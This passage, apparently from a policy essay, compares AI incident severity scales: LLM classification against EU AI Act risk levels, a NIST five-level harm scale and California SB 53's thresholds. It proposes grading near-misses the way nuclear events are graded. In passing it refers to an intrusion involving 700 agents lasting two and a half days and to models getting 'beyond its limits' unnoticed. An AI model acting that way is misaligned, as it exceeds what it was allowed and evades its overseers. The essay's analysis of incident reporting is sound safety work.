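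The models did worse on legal categories. When they assigned incidents to the EU AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight matched the human consensus less often than chance would predict. With clearer instructions, the best model reached the human standard. The researchers developed and tested those instructions on the same ten incidents, so they plan to check the instructions on new incidents.

A severity score like this is good enough for sorting reports, and *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presents the tool only as a proof of concept. The score would be a poor basis for a fine. If a law required a report for every incident rated 4 or above, the developer's expert and the state's expert could sincerely disagree about whether an incident was a 3 or a 4. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people is much easier to apply once investigators have counted the victims.

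Different scales can also grade the same harm very differently. NIST, the American standards institute, hosts slides with another five-level scale, which experts used to judge how much harm AI might do between 2025 and 2030. Level 3, "substantial", covers 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, so one death and 51 deaths get the same grade, while a loss of $1 billion is at least one level higher. Severe injuries without deaths are level 2, "minor", so an incident that gravely injured 51 people could be catastrophic under California's definition but minor on this scale.

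Both scales measure harm that has already happened or that experts expect. The Hugging Face intrusion would presumably score low on both, for the same reason it fell below SB 53's thresholds. The international scale for nuclear events handles such cases better, because it also grades failures of safety systems that harmed nobody. An AI version might grade how far a model got beyond its limits, how long it took anyone to notice, and what it could have reached. A break-in that involved 700 agents and lasted two and a half days would then rank well above one that engineers stopped within minutes, even if neither did much damage.
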